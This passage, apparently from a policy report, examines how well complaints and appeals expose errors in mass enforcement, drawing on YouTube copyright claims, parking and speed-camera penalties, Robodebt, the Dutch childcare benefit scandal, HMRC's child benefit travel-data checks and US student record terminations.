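The complaint condition implies that uploaders should appeal if they know how good their chances are, but other incentives discourage them. An uploader whose appeal fails may receive a copyright strike, a formal mark against her account, if the copyright owner has the video removed. Someone whose channel is her livelihood may accept a wrong claim on one video to avoid that risk. In the second half of 2023, uploaders lost about 1.4 million disputes and did not appeal 94% of them. Yet 54% of the appeals that YouTube received in that period succeeded, as did 75% in 2025. The uploaders who gave up may have had weaker cases, but probably more than a few had cases as good as the ones that won.

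Discounts for early payment have a similar effect. In the London borough of Bromley, motorists paid 82,076 of the penalties issued in 2024–25, 68,125 of them at the reduced rate, according to Bromley Council's *Annual parking services performance report 2024/25*. The discount attracts people who broke the rules as well as people who think they didn't but doubt they can prove it.

People with weak cases can also have strong reasons to appeal. Nearly 69,000 vehicles received ten or more speed-camera notices in New York in 2023. An owner with ten notices owes $500 and is probably familiar with the form, so she may contest them all, while someone with one wrong notice may just pay it. That is a guess, but it would help to explain why 86% of hearings ended in a guilty verdict. Another explanation is that the law allows few defences. The camera doesn't photograph the driver, and the owner is liable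 no matter who was driving.

The European figures are consistent with persistent people having better cases. Platforms reversed 30% of the decisions that users contested internally. Dispute bodies, which mostly see people whom the platform has already turned down, overturned 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025) gives a figure of more than three-quarters from the Appeals Centre's first report. But a platform may be more lenient toward its own decisions than an outsider would be, so the higher rates do not prove that the cases were stronger.

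The strength of a case sometimes depends little on the individual. State cameras at a road-works zone in Rochester, New York, produced 25,000 speeding tickets in 24 days. In *Discrepancies in photos and late notices lead to dismissals*, News10NBC reports that a court dismissed several of the first tickets to reach it, and that drivers' main argument was that the zone had no sign showing the 40-mile-an-hour limit. If that argument is right, it applies to nearly everyone the cameras caught there, including the thousands who paid. An error rate near the top of the range is quite possible for a batch like this one.

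### Low stakes, poor notice or accurate decisions?

New York's contest rate may be low because $50 isn't worth a hearing. PIP decisions involve much more money, since most new awards to people aged 25 or over now last four years and a refusal can deprive a claimant of thousands of pounds. People contest them about six times as often as speed-camera penalties. But PIP decisions also seem to be wrong more often. The DWP changes the award in 28% of first reviews, and tribunals overturn another 3% of all initial decisions at a hearing, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the stakes from the effect of errors.

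Penalties of similar size make a better test. Parking penalties in Southend-on-Sea, on the English coast, are £50 or £70 before any discount. Motorists challenged 25,095 of the 78,540 issued in 2024–25, or 32%, according to Southend-on-Sea City Council's *Annual parking and enforcement report 2024*. That is eleven times New York's rate, though the penalty is not much larger. A Southend motorist only has to write to the council, while a New York owner has to ask for a hearing. In Bromley, people informally challenged about 17% of penalties and made formal representations, the next step, against about 7%. The rate is far lower in Highland Council's *Penalty Charge Notices (PCNs) issued*, which records formal appeals against 0.16% of the Scottish council's penalties since 2018. Small stakes do discourage people, but the effort required to contest a penalty also matters a lot. Contest rates are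 also hard to compare without knowing which stage each one counts.

A comparison with Scotland also suggests that stakes only partly explain why people contest decisions. The Scottish government has replaced PIP with Adult Disability Payment, which pays similar amounts on similar criteria. The Scottish Commission on Social Security's *Literature Review Decision making for Adult Disability Payment* (2026) examines why PIP decisions are more likely to be reconsidered than decisions on the Scottish benefit. Since the stakes are about the same, the reason must lie in the decisions or in how the two governments treat claimants.

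Poor notice cannot explain much of why so few people contest decisions at the first stage in New York or on YouTube, because the city writes to every owner and YouTube warns uploaders of a likely claim while the video is still uploading. Notice may matter more at the later stages. Users lost roughly 115 million internal complaints to platforms in the Digital Services Act's first two years, but dispute bodies reviewed only about 1,800 disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. The Appeals Centre has blamed platforms for doing too little to tell users of their rights. It received nine times as many eligible cases in March 2026 as in April 2025. Platforms' decisions are unlikely to have worsened that much in a year, so more people had probably heard of the Centre, although a change in which disputes qualify could also explain the increase.

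YouTube has observed that uploaders dispute few copyright claims, particularly automated ones. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that they disputed 0.54% of automated Content ID claims that year and 1.13% of those that copyright owners made by hand. The software may make fewer mistakes, or uploaders may resent a claim more when a person has singled them out, as Felstiner and colleagues would predict. The digital-rights group EFF rejects the idea that YouTube's system is balanced, arguing that users lack the time and money to lobby the company and have no comparable platform to move to.

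Better evidence comes from the other tools copyright owners can use to have a video removed. The uploader faces the same consequence whichever tool the owner uses, so the stakes hardly vary.

| Tool, second half of 2023 | Requests that YouTube rejected as abuse | Removals that uploaders contested |
|---|---|---|
| Public web form, open to anyone | 6.2% | 7.5% |
| Copyright Match Tool, limited access | 1.0% | 1.8% |
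| Enterprise form, limited access | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Uploaders contested removals about four or five times as often when the request came through the tool with the most false claims. This is good evidence that people respond to errors as well as to stakes, but a weaker measure of how many errors there were. YouTube itself decided which requests were abusive, and it refused to pass on about three-quarters of the uploaders' challenges, usually because they were incomplete or did not explain the uploader's right to use the material. Uploaders contested only 0.4% of Content ID claims in the same period. Those claims may be more accurate than removal requests, but they also usually take some of the uploader's advertising revenue rather than remove the video, so fewer errors and lower stakes would both predict the lower rate.

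New York's camera program has some features that should keep errors rare. The ten-mile-per-hour margin means that a small overstatement of speed matters only to drivers close to the threshold. The contractor, Verra, discards doubtful images before a city technician reviews the rest, and together they rejected 45% of recorded events in 2023.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Department of Transportation's Speed Camera* (2024) concluded that the department had issued its notices accurately. The auditors reviewed its procedures and checked calibration certificates for 50 randomly chosen cameras. They also examined 195 random speeding events out of 424,528 and found that Verra had misjudged 12 of them and lacked the evidence to justify its decisions on another 11. But Verra had rejected all 195 events, so the drivers had no penalty to contest. The auditors describe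 no comparable random sample of the notices that owners had received.

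## Why did complaints take years to stop Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefit recoveries?

When software applies one bad rule to everyone, a single complaint about the rule could in principle expose all the mistakes it caused. The drivers in Rochester who blamed a missing speed-limit sign made this kind of argument. Complaints are a poor guide to an agency's error rate when every mistake has its own cause.

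In theory, automation makes complaints more powerful. If a rule wrongly puts 400,000 people in debt and only one in 10,000 complains, the overseer still receives 40 complaints with the same cause. But a complaint can stop the rule only if somebody judges the rule itself, not just the complainant's own figures, and the people in charge of the rule hear of that judgment and either obey it or appeal.

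Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for about four years, and the Dutch recoveries of childcare benefit for most of a decade, even though both look like ideal cases for this argument. Officials in each country applied one harsh rule to thousands of people, and many of those people complained.

### One year's pay divided by 26

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, gives the fullest account of Robodebt. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains how the scheme calculated debts.

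Australian benefits depend on what a recipient earns in each fortnight. From 2015 the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared what recipients had declared with what their employers had reported to the tax office. Employers often reported only a total for the whole tax year. If the figures differed and the recipient did not explain why, the department used income averaging, which meant dividing the employer's total equally among the fortnights it covered and assuming that she had earned that much in each.

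Suppose a shop worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights. While out of work, she receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight and correctly declares that she has no earnings. Under a simplified version of the rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $200 a fortnight. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which the department averages over 26 fortnights to get $1,000 a fortnight. Earnings of $1,000 would have cut her benefit by $400, so although she owes nothing, the department concludes that it overpaid her by $400 in each of the 13 fortnights. It demands $5,200 plus a 10% penalty, a total of $5,720.

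A colleague might earn $1,000 every fortnight, claim the same benefit for 13 fortnights and hide her earnings. She would have the same annual total but a real debt of $5,200. Nobody can tell from the tax record alone which woman has the real debt.

Before Robodebt, Human Services picked out about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. An officer contacted each recipient and, if necessary, asked employers for details. The new scheme covered 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years, and recipients had to prove the department wrong. Some of the earnings dated back five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had closed. Officials left their division's telephone number off the letters so that people would reply online.

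Many people never replied, often because the department had written to an old address. In 2015 trials, about 60% of recipients did not respond. Others went online and confirmed the employer's total because it was correct for the year, but the department had not warned them that it would then average that total. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

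Human Services had good reason to expect mistakes before the scheme began. In 2014 it compared debts calculated by averaging with the amounts that officers worked out by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's summary of the commission's report. Some of those differences may have been small, but an overseer could never have learned such a figure from complaints.

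### What the first complaints achieved

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for benefits law. Its lawyers advised in 2014 that debts calculated by averaging might be inconsistent with that law, and ministers were briefed in February 2015 that the law would have to change. The proposal sent to Cabinet a month later did not mention averaging and falsely promised that the way income was assessed would not change. The government expected the package containing the proposal to save $1.7 billion over five years.

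People raised alarms about Robodebt early. Colleen Taylor, an officer who checked files for Human Services, warned her superiors in early 2016 that the new process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly. In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. By December the press and social media were full of accounts from people with demonstrably wrong debts, many of whom had first heard of the debt from a debt collector. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, told the minister that averaging income was producing errors. Andrew Wilkie, an independent member of parliament, says he took constituents' cases to ministers and the ombudsman that year.

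Within four months of the full launch, the government had heard from victims, an employee, a campaign group and a legislator. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, responded by making the online system easier to use and requiring a manual step before anyone's income was averaged. According to the summary from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, he did nothing about the two fundamental objections, to averaging itself and to making recipients disprove their debts.

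Complaining also became riskier. The government answered its critics partly by singling out recipients who had complained, and the commission judged that Tudge had abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism. This raised *c* in the complaint condition, because someone with a wrong debt now had to consider that details of her case might end up in a newspaper.

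The public argument about accuracy was also confused. About 80% of the letters sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt, so critics spoke of a 20% error rate, which the department denied. The 20% counted only recipients who had managed to clear themselves. It left out the other 80%, many of whom had a debt only because the department had averaged their income.

### An ombudsman with half the file

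In January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an inquiry into Robodebt on his own initiative. Complaints (the "fire alarm") had led to an active investigation (the "police patrol"), as McCubbins and Schwartz's theory allows. The inquiry was probably the best chance to end the scheme early.

Officials from Social Services met the ombudsman's staff on 16 January and did not mention the 2014 legal advice. They then obtained new advice from one of the lawyers who had written it. She now said that the government could use averaging "as a last resort" when a recipient had not supplied information, though she cited no statute or case. Social Services at first gave the ombudsman only this second advice. When his office pressed for more, officials handed over the 2014 advice too, with the untrue explanation that Human Services had since changed the scheme to meet the lawyers' concerns.

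The ombudsman reported in April 2017 that Robodebt had many technical problems but that its rules accurately reflected the law. For the next two years, ministers and officials cited his report against journalists, academics, opposition politicians and a Senate committee. His inquiry made the scheme harder to stop, because every later complainant had to explain why he was wrong.

Deception explains much of this failure, but perhaps not all of it. The law that based benefits on actual fortnightly income was public, and the commission thought the officials' explanation was unconvincing even without further investigation. Just as an ombudsman's staff can check a photograph of a car without trusting the agency that took it, they could have asked an independent lawyer whether averaging was legal instead of relying on the departments that wanted to continue it.

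### Rulings that nobody had to follow

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. Appealing required confidence and some understanding of how the department had calculated the debt, which its letters did not explain. Several people still won, and tribunal members correctly identified the legal flaw. On 8 March 2017, one member ruled that averaging was unlawful because it gave too little evidence to establish a debt.

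The government could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier if it disagreed. Instead, Human Services complied with the tribunal in each case, usually by obtaining better evidence of that person's earnings, and kept averaging everyone else's. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions, so other recipients had no easy way to learn of them. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* points out that an appeal would have made the cases public. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted to the commission that she had never read the key 2017 ruling.

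Galanter's repeat player settles cases to avoid bad precedents. Human Services could avoid them even when it lost, because a first-tier ruling did not stop it from treating the next person the same way. The refunds it eventually paid came to about $2,000 a person, so conceding a case cost it roughly that much. Losing in a higher court would have endangered the whole scheme, under which it raised about $1.75 billion in debts that it later had to cancel or refund.

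The law required the government to take relevant tribunal decisions into account. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes a Federal Court judge who concluded in 2021 that so many people need not have suffered if the government had heeded the rulings or appealed against them.

An article had more effect than the earlier rulings. Terry Carney, a law professor who had decided against averaging while on the tribunal, published his legal objections in April 2018. Another tribunal member then relied on them in a ruling that reached Social Services, which prompted the department to consult the law firm Clayton Utz. In a draft of August 2018, the firm advised that the law did not allow averaging. Nobody at Social Services asked for a final version or acted on the draft. In 2017, the head of Human Services had likewise decided not to take delivery of a critical report on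 the scheme by the consultants PwC.

### Two applications to the Federal Court

Federal Court cases were harder for Human Services to contain. In 2019 two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, asked the court to review their debts. The government's lawyers advised in Masterton's case that averaging had no legal basis. The department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case, rather than defend averaging and risk a public ruling.

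This might have worked, but she was not the only applicant, and the department had also followed its lawyers' suggestion to consult the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government. He advised in September 2019 that averaged income could not establish a debt without evidence that the person had earned steadily. The government then settled Amato's case, this time with a court declaration that averaging alone was not enough. On 19 November 2019 the minister announced that the department would stop raising debts based on averaging alone.

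A group of recipients began a class action on the same day. In May 2020, after the Solicitor-General warned the government that it was bound to lose part of that case, the government announced it would refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel unpaid debts. It settled the class action that November. In September 2025, after the commission's findings gave the recipients grounds to reopen the settlement, the government agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation, subject to the court's approval.

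The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended changes where complaints had failed. It said the tribunal's successor should publish first-tier social security rulings that involve significant points of law. It also said the departments should have a system for bringing such rulings to senior officials' attention, and that department heads should have a legal duty to help the ombudsman. The Australian Government accepted 56 of the commission's recommendations, some only in principle.

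The commission also referred six people to a new anti-corruption body. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, of Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services while the two departments were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015. Serena Wilson, of Social Services, had intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who was minister for social services in 2015. It referred nobody to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence, and witnesses' main admissions to it could not be used in a criminal court.

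According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026), all the investigations that followed the commission have now ended. One mother, who had $11,500 taken from her bank account by the government without warning, called the lack of consequences disappointing but not surprising. The findings against the two officials came eleven and nine years after the conduct, so they are probably a weak deterrent.

### Repaying everything for a small mistake

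The Netherlands has paid a childcare allowance since 2005. The Tax and Customs Administration pays it to parents in advance, and parents must cover part of the cost themselves. Until 2011 the administration's computers were so poor that officials could check claims only after payment, sometimes five years later. If they found any error, such as a parent's contribution that was slightly too small, they could set the whole year's allowance to zero. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, calls this the "all or nothing" approach.

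Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, of which the allowance covers €10,000 and the mother must pay €2,000. She has proof of paying only €1,700, so she can account for €11,700, or 97.5% of the cost. If the administration reduced her allowance in proportion, she would repay €250. Under the "all or nothing" rule, she has to repay the full €10,000, forty times as much.

If officials thought she had acted with malice or gross negligence, they also refused her a repayment plan based on what she could afford. She then had to repay the debt in 24 equal instalments of about €417 a month. If she could not pay, the administration could seize her car or force her to sell her home.

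Software played a smaller part in the Dutch case than in Robodebt. From 2013, after a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to claim other Dutch benefits, the administration used a computer model more to select suspicious applications. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect claims and used several dozen indicators. Officials then checked the selected applications by hand. The Dutch data protection authority later found that the model had used applicants' nationality in a discriminatory way. DutchNews (2021) reports that the tax office admitted singling out about 11,000 families for scrutiny because of dual nationality. The parliamentary inquiry excluded the risk profiles and the administration's fraud blacklist from its scope.

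A special team of officials looked for childcare organisations suspected of arranging fraud, and the administration stopped payments to all of their customers, sometimes without warning and before investigating any of the parents. The administration had received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it recouped the money every year by reducing incorrect benefit payments. Like the Australian department, it had a financial target that would be harder to reach if it corrected its errors honestly.

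The Dutch parliament had passed a law that gave parents little protection. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills, had recommended a hardship clause to let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, in effect because exceptions would disrupt a benefits office that had to run like a machine.

### Each warning had a name attached

Dutch ministers received warnings for years. A motion in the House of Representatives in 2010 or 2011 concerned parents who had used the childcare organisation De Appelbloesem. In early 2013 officials told Lodewijk Asscher, the minister for social affairs, that those parents had to repay large sums, and he asked no further questions. That August his officials reported that full repayment was a very severe penalty for parents who had believed advertisements for free childcare. Over the following year, parents and people writing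 on their behalf sent him letters. In late 2014 the tax administration itself raised concerns about the approach after another case, De Parel. Eric Wiebes, the junior finance minister, asked about it but changed nothing.

The case that eventually ended the practice involved parents who used a childminding agency that officials called CAF 11. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, represented many of these families in court. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report on 232 of the families, which found that the administration's treatment of them had been disproportionately harsh. Menno Snel, who succeeded Wiebes that October, at first regarded CAF 11 as an isolated case whose problems officials had solved or were solving.

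De Appelbloesem, De Parel and CAF 11 had the same problem, but ministers heard about each as a complaint involving one organisation and its customers. Treating CAF 11 as an isolated case might get some parents help, but it left the rule that had ruined them in force for everyone else, just as conceding one driver's appeal leaves a rule in force for other drivers.

Reporters at RTL Nieuws and the newspaper *Trouw* kept covering the story, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions. Officials did not always answer honestly. NL Times' *Top officials lied in childcare allowance scandal investigation* (2021) reports that in 2019 junior officials suggested leaving an internal memo out of the files so that it would not come up in answers to parliament or public records requests. Their superiors did not object, and the memo became public only by chance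 in October 2020, after questions from Omtzigt. The inquiry found that the House had repeatedly received incomplete, inaccurate or late information.

Snel told the inquiry that he began to doubt in March 2019 that CAF 11 was an isolated case, and that he understood the scale of the problem by June. His predecessors testified under oath that they had never understood it, but they had their own records to defend, and the inquiry's chronology shows that Asscher and Wiebes had each received warnings. Even if they were telling the truth, they had not asked the obvious question of how many other parents officials were treating the same way.

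### Why the highest court agreed

Parents could appeal, and final appeals went to a division of the Council of State, which had recommended a hardship clause in 2004. For years the division upheld the full repayments. The tax administration had wanted such rulings and had taken its method to court to establish a precedent.

The judges read the law to mean that a parent who had not met every condition was entitled to nothing, so the administration had to recover everything it had paid her. The law had no hardship clause, but a judge who found this excessive could have reduced the sum under general principles of good administration, such as proportionality between a fault and its consequences. The inquiry committee was particularly struck that the court set those principles aside until October 2019.

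Dutch judges may have been slow to stop the recoveries partly because they heard the cases one at a time. A judge deciding whether one mother could account for €300 would have had to look beyond the file to see how many families had lost their homes in the same way. Each ruling also made it harder to decide the next case differently, because that would imply that earlier parents had wrongly lost. These are guesses about the judges' reasons, but either would affect any court that hears challenges to a mass programme individually.

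The committee blamed parliament and the cabinet for the inflexible law, but it also said that the courts had helped to enforce it "over and above what was prescribed by law". The court's ruling of 23 October 2019 is good evidence for that criticism. In it, the court ended the "all or nothing" approach without waiting for parliament to act, which suggests that judges could probably have read the law more leniently before then.

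The following month, an advisory committee concluded that the tax administration had been institutionally biased in the CAF 11 case, and in March 2020 two further reports showed that the problems went well beyond it. The government promised victims €30,000 each, then resigned over the scandal in January 2021. A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2024), examined how the scandal could have happened. Its main conclusion was that all three branches of government had been blind to their unjust treatment of citizens.

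DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reported that many parents were still waiting for effective compensation. One couple was still trying to get back children whom the authorities had placed in foster care.

### Five hundred complaints, one response

The hopeful argument is right that a shared rule produces many chances to discover the mistake. If each sound complaint independently had a 1% chance of ending the scheme, 500 of them would have a more than 99% chance of ending it.

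But the complaints were not independent. When an agency or a court applies a fixed rule to complaints, they fail together, just as the original decisions were wrong together. Human Services responded to one adverse ruling after another by correcting the individual's debt and carrying on, so the tenth ruling had little more chance of changing the rule than the first. Dutch judges followed their own precedents, so the next parent with the same argument could expect the same answer.

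The burden of proof made this worse. If an Australian found her old payslips and showed that her own debt was wrong, officials could take this as a sign that the scheme worked, because it had let her correct the figure. Someone who had lost her payslips could not show that her debt was wrong. To challenge the rule itself, a recipient needed to argue that the department had to prove the debt, and most had no reason to know that this argument existed.

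Publishing rulings would have helped in Australia, where recipients won cases that hardly anyone heard about. It would not have been enough in the Netherlands, because the precedents there favoured the tax administration and gave other parents reason to think an appeal was probably hopeless.

In both countries, the government abandoned the rule after complaints reached people who did not depend on the agency's account of it. Amato's application brought averaging before a court whose rulings bound the Australian government, and the government settled instead of defending the method. In the Netherlands, an ombudsman, journalists and two legislators kept up the pressure until ministers accepted that CAF 11 was not unusual. An overseer may therefore gain more from a second, independent route for complaints than from more complaints through the first. Both rules still lasted for years, and the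 people who challenged them needed far more persistence than the theory of fire-alarm oversight assumes.

### What if people had done it all by hand?

Both affairs have become standard warnings about automation, but much of the harm did not come from software.

| | Robodebt | Dutch recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in the software | It deleted some declared income and counted some earnings twice | The selection model used nationality |
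| Faults of policy | Averaging without other evidence, and making recipients disprove debts | Stopping payments to whole groups, and treating small errors as gross negligence |
| Faults of law | The law already required actual fortnightly income | No hardship clause, and full repayment as the courts read the law |

The debts were unlawful whether officers or software calculated them, because both applied the same rule. Human Services officers began using averaged income on a large scale in July 2015, before the online system existed. The department reintroduced a manual step in 2017 and later hired many temporary staff to deal with recipients, but it did not change the rule. Even if a programmer had stopped the system from counting earnings twice, the shop worker would still have received a demand for $5,720.

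In the Netherlands, parents faced the same repayment whether an official or the model had selected them for a check. A fairer model would have spread the checks more evenly across nationalities, but it would not have reduced what those selected had to repay.

Automation mattered most for the scale of Robodebt. Human Services had reviewed about 20,000 files a year, and the online system sent out that many letters in a week, roughly fifty times the rate. The government could not have hoped for such large savings without that increase. Automation also removed some of the people best placed to notice that the rule was wrong. Colleen Taylor saw the problem because her job was to examine files, and an online system that works as its designers intended needs few people like her. But her superiors ignored her, so it is hard to argue that a thousand more officers would have stopped the scheme.

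## Why did complaints change two mass enforcement programmes within weeks?

Complaints sometimes work within weeks. The British tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), stopped opening a new kind of child benefit enquiry at the end of October 2025, about six weeks after it began sending them out in large numbers. On 25 April 2025 the US government began to restore foreign students' immigration records, 23 days after an official asked in one email for hundreds of the records to be terminated. In both programmes, officials used software to match a long list of people against a database, then imposed a sanction with little further review.

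### A flight out and no flight back

About 6.9 million British families receive child benefit, which now pays £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each additional child. Claimants must normally live in the United Kingdom. A parent who claims for a newborn may have no further contact with HMRC until the child is 16, so payments can continue for years if the family emigrates without reporting it. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to find these families.

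HMRC asked the Home Office, which runs border control, to identify claimants who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. The Home Office's records come mainly from passenger details that airlines must send before a flight, so they show who planned to travel. Someone with a flight out and no recorded flight back looked like an emigrant.

Suppose a mother flies from Belfast to Spain for a week, flies back to Dublin and drives home across the Irish border. The Home Office has a record of her departure but none of her return. The records could look the same for a family that cancelled its holiday because of illness, or for one that flew to France and came back by ferry.

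HMRC knew that the data could not prove where anyone lived. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked its Pay As You Earn (PAYE) records, which show whether someone has a job in Britain with tax deducted from their wages. This removed 527 of the 4,183 matches. HMRC then opened enquiries into the other 3,656 claimants, suspended their payments at once and asked them for proof of residence. It found that 61% were ineligible and estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments.

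When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, the experienced staff were not available, so it used temporary staff. It decided that the employment check was too difficult for them and moved it to the end of the process. It also sent anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area a 14-page form with 73 questions. Staff had made both decisions at a workshop in May, and no senior official was responsible for the scheme as a whole. The Home Office also accidentally searched five years of travel instead of one, so some parents had to explain absences from before their child was born.

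By the end of October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. It told the auditors that this was not automated decision-making, because a member of staff made each decision to suspend. But without the employment check, that person had little evidence except the match.

### The telephone calls

HMRC handled 132 calls about the scheme in the week beginning 15 September, 1,131 two weeks later, and 3,205 in the week beginning 27 October. Much of the increase came from the growing number of enquiries, though calls also rose from 4% of active enquiries to 16%. In one week in August, calls had reached 10% of active enquiries, but there were only 85 of them.

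HMRC realised in mid-October that it had to act, although its count of formal complaints about child benefit had not risen. An overseer who watched only that count would have seen nothing wrong. Journalists also raised the alarm. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* credits its own articles and the Guardian's with exposing HMRC's use of faulty travel data, including airline bookings that nobody had used. Members of parliament passed on constituents' cases, and the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which oversees HMRC, raised concerns.

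HMRC responded quickly but not immediately. In the week beginning 20 October, it opened 5,240 more enquiries, the most of any week. It then restored a simpler employment check, on 29 October according to Beyond the Vote (2025), and stopped opening new enquiries. By mid-November, it had used the check to reinstate 5,327 claimants' payments automatically. Other claimants could now confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in Britain. HMRC also apologised and gave people four more weeks to reply.

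The pilot had harmed eligible families as well. HMRC suspended payments to 3,656 claimants in 2024, and 1,411 of them (39%) turned out to be eligible. HMRC still counted the pilot as a success, partly because its other child benefit enquiries found an even smaller share of wrong claims. The expanded scheme suspended about ten times as many eligible claimants, most of them within six weeks. If HMRC had expanded it more slowly, it might have gone on suspending eligible families for much longer before anyone objected loudly enough to change it.

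### Eight thousand, fourteen thousand or seventeen thousand?

Published counts of eligible claimants who lost their payments range from "over 8000" to more than 17,000. The best current figure, about 14,400, comes from a letter to the Treasury Committee by HMRC's chief executive (Marks, 2026) and covers decisions up to 27 July 2026.

The National Audit Office's press summary gives the lowest figure for genuine claimants whose payments HMRC suspended without warning. The full report lists 8,829 claimants whom HMRC confirmed as eligible after an enquiry and, separately, 5,327 whom it cleared through the employment check. The summary seems to count only the first group. But HMRC ran the check after suspending payments, so both groups lost their money without warning. Together they make up 14,156 people, or 59% of the total, which matches the percentage in a note to the press summary.

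The highest figure, 71%, came from HMRC's own numbers. Marks gave them to MPs in January 2026, and GB News reported them in *HMRC slammed for 'egregious error' as 71% wrongly accused*. He corrected them by letter in March because HMRC had mistakenly included people whose cases it had assessed but never opened. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) summarises the letter.

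| Date of count | Eligible | Ineligible | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026, later corrected | Over 17,000 | About 1,100 | The rest |
| March 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | About 500 |
| April 2026, National Audit Office | 14,156 | 9,010 | 628 |
| 27 July 2026 | About 14,400 | About 9,300 | About 100 |

The January figures also made the scheme look less accurate than it was, because HMRC could clear an eligible family as soon as it replied but had to wait for a deadline to pass before ruling against one that didn't reply. On the corrected figures, HMRC had found the family ineligible in 8% of the cases closed by December and 41% of those closed by February. An overseer who judges a programme by its first completed appeals could underestimate its accuracy for the same reason.

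Even the July figures are uncertain. HMRC treated people who never replied as ineligible, but some of them may have been living in Britain and missed or misunderstood the letter. Other claimants may have kept the benefit wrongly because HMRC accepted their word over the telephone. HMRC thinks this is why it found a smaller share of ineligible claims than in the pilot.

### The scheme returns

HMRC estimates that the 23,794 enquiries saved £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had expected in the first year. It had projected savings of £366 million over five years. Marks now expects savings to fall short of the £350 million in the government's 2024 budget forecast, but has not yet published a new estimate.

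HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, at first opening only 50 new enquiries a week. Claimants now have a month to reply before it suspends their payments. HMRC has put the employment check back at the start, added ferry and Channel Tunnel records, and excluded people from Northern Ireland who travel to Ireland. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, finding almost half of the claimants in the closed cases ineligible. This suggests that travel data can identify many wrong payments without HMRC first cutting off everyone it suspects. HMRC also wants to look further back in the travel records again, this time excluding absences that ended before the family claimed.

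MPs have criticised how HMRC ran the scheme more than the idea behind it. Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* reports the Treasury Committee's reaction in November 2025. Its *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* reports that, after the auditors reported in June 2026, the chair of the Public Accounts Committee praised HMRC for testing an innovative method, but he too had reservations about the expansion. His committee has opened its own inquiry, and its *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* asked for evidence by 3 July 2026 on how governments can manage the risks of trying new ways to tackle fraud.

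### Fifteen minutes for 735 students

The US government keeps a record of every foreign student in SEVIS, a database that universities also use. In spring 2025 it terminated thousands of these records. The best source on how it did so is the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025), from a case brought by a student, Akshar Patel. At the hearing on 29 April, Judge Ana Reyes questioned Andre Watson, a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security.

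Watson said that 10 to 20 employees, helped by contractors, had run just under 1.3 million students' names through the National Crime Information Center, a police database. The database includes people who were arrested but never convicted, as well as missing persons. The search produced more than 16,000 matches. After removing matches that seemed to be for someone else, officials sent just over 6,400 names to the State Department, which issues visas. The department revoked more than 3,000 visas and sent all the names back.

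Emails in the case show how quickly officials decided. On the afternoon of 1 April, Watson sent the State Department a list of 735 students that included Patel. The State Department answered at 3.35 the next afternoon. It asked Homeland Security to terminate the records of students without a valid visa, and asked in what order it should revoke the others' visas. At 3.50 a division chief at Homeland Security replied, asking for everyone's record to be terminated. Reason quotes a ruling by another federal judge, Jeffrey White, that attributes the fifteen minutes to the State Department, but the emails Reyes read out in court show that it was Homeland Security that took fifteen minutes to reply.

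Patel's supposed crime was speeding, for which he had been cited for reckless driving in Texas. The case was dismissed, and he said he had told the government about it at least twice. The government's lawyer accepted that Patel had been in the country lawfully all along, and said a terminated record was only a "red flag" for his university or another agency to follow up. But the reason given on the record was failure to maintain his immigration status, which the lawyer conceded was probably the wrong choice from a drop-down menu. A student who looked up that reason on the government's website could conclude that he had to leave the country at once.

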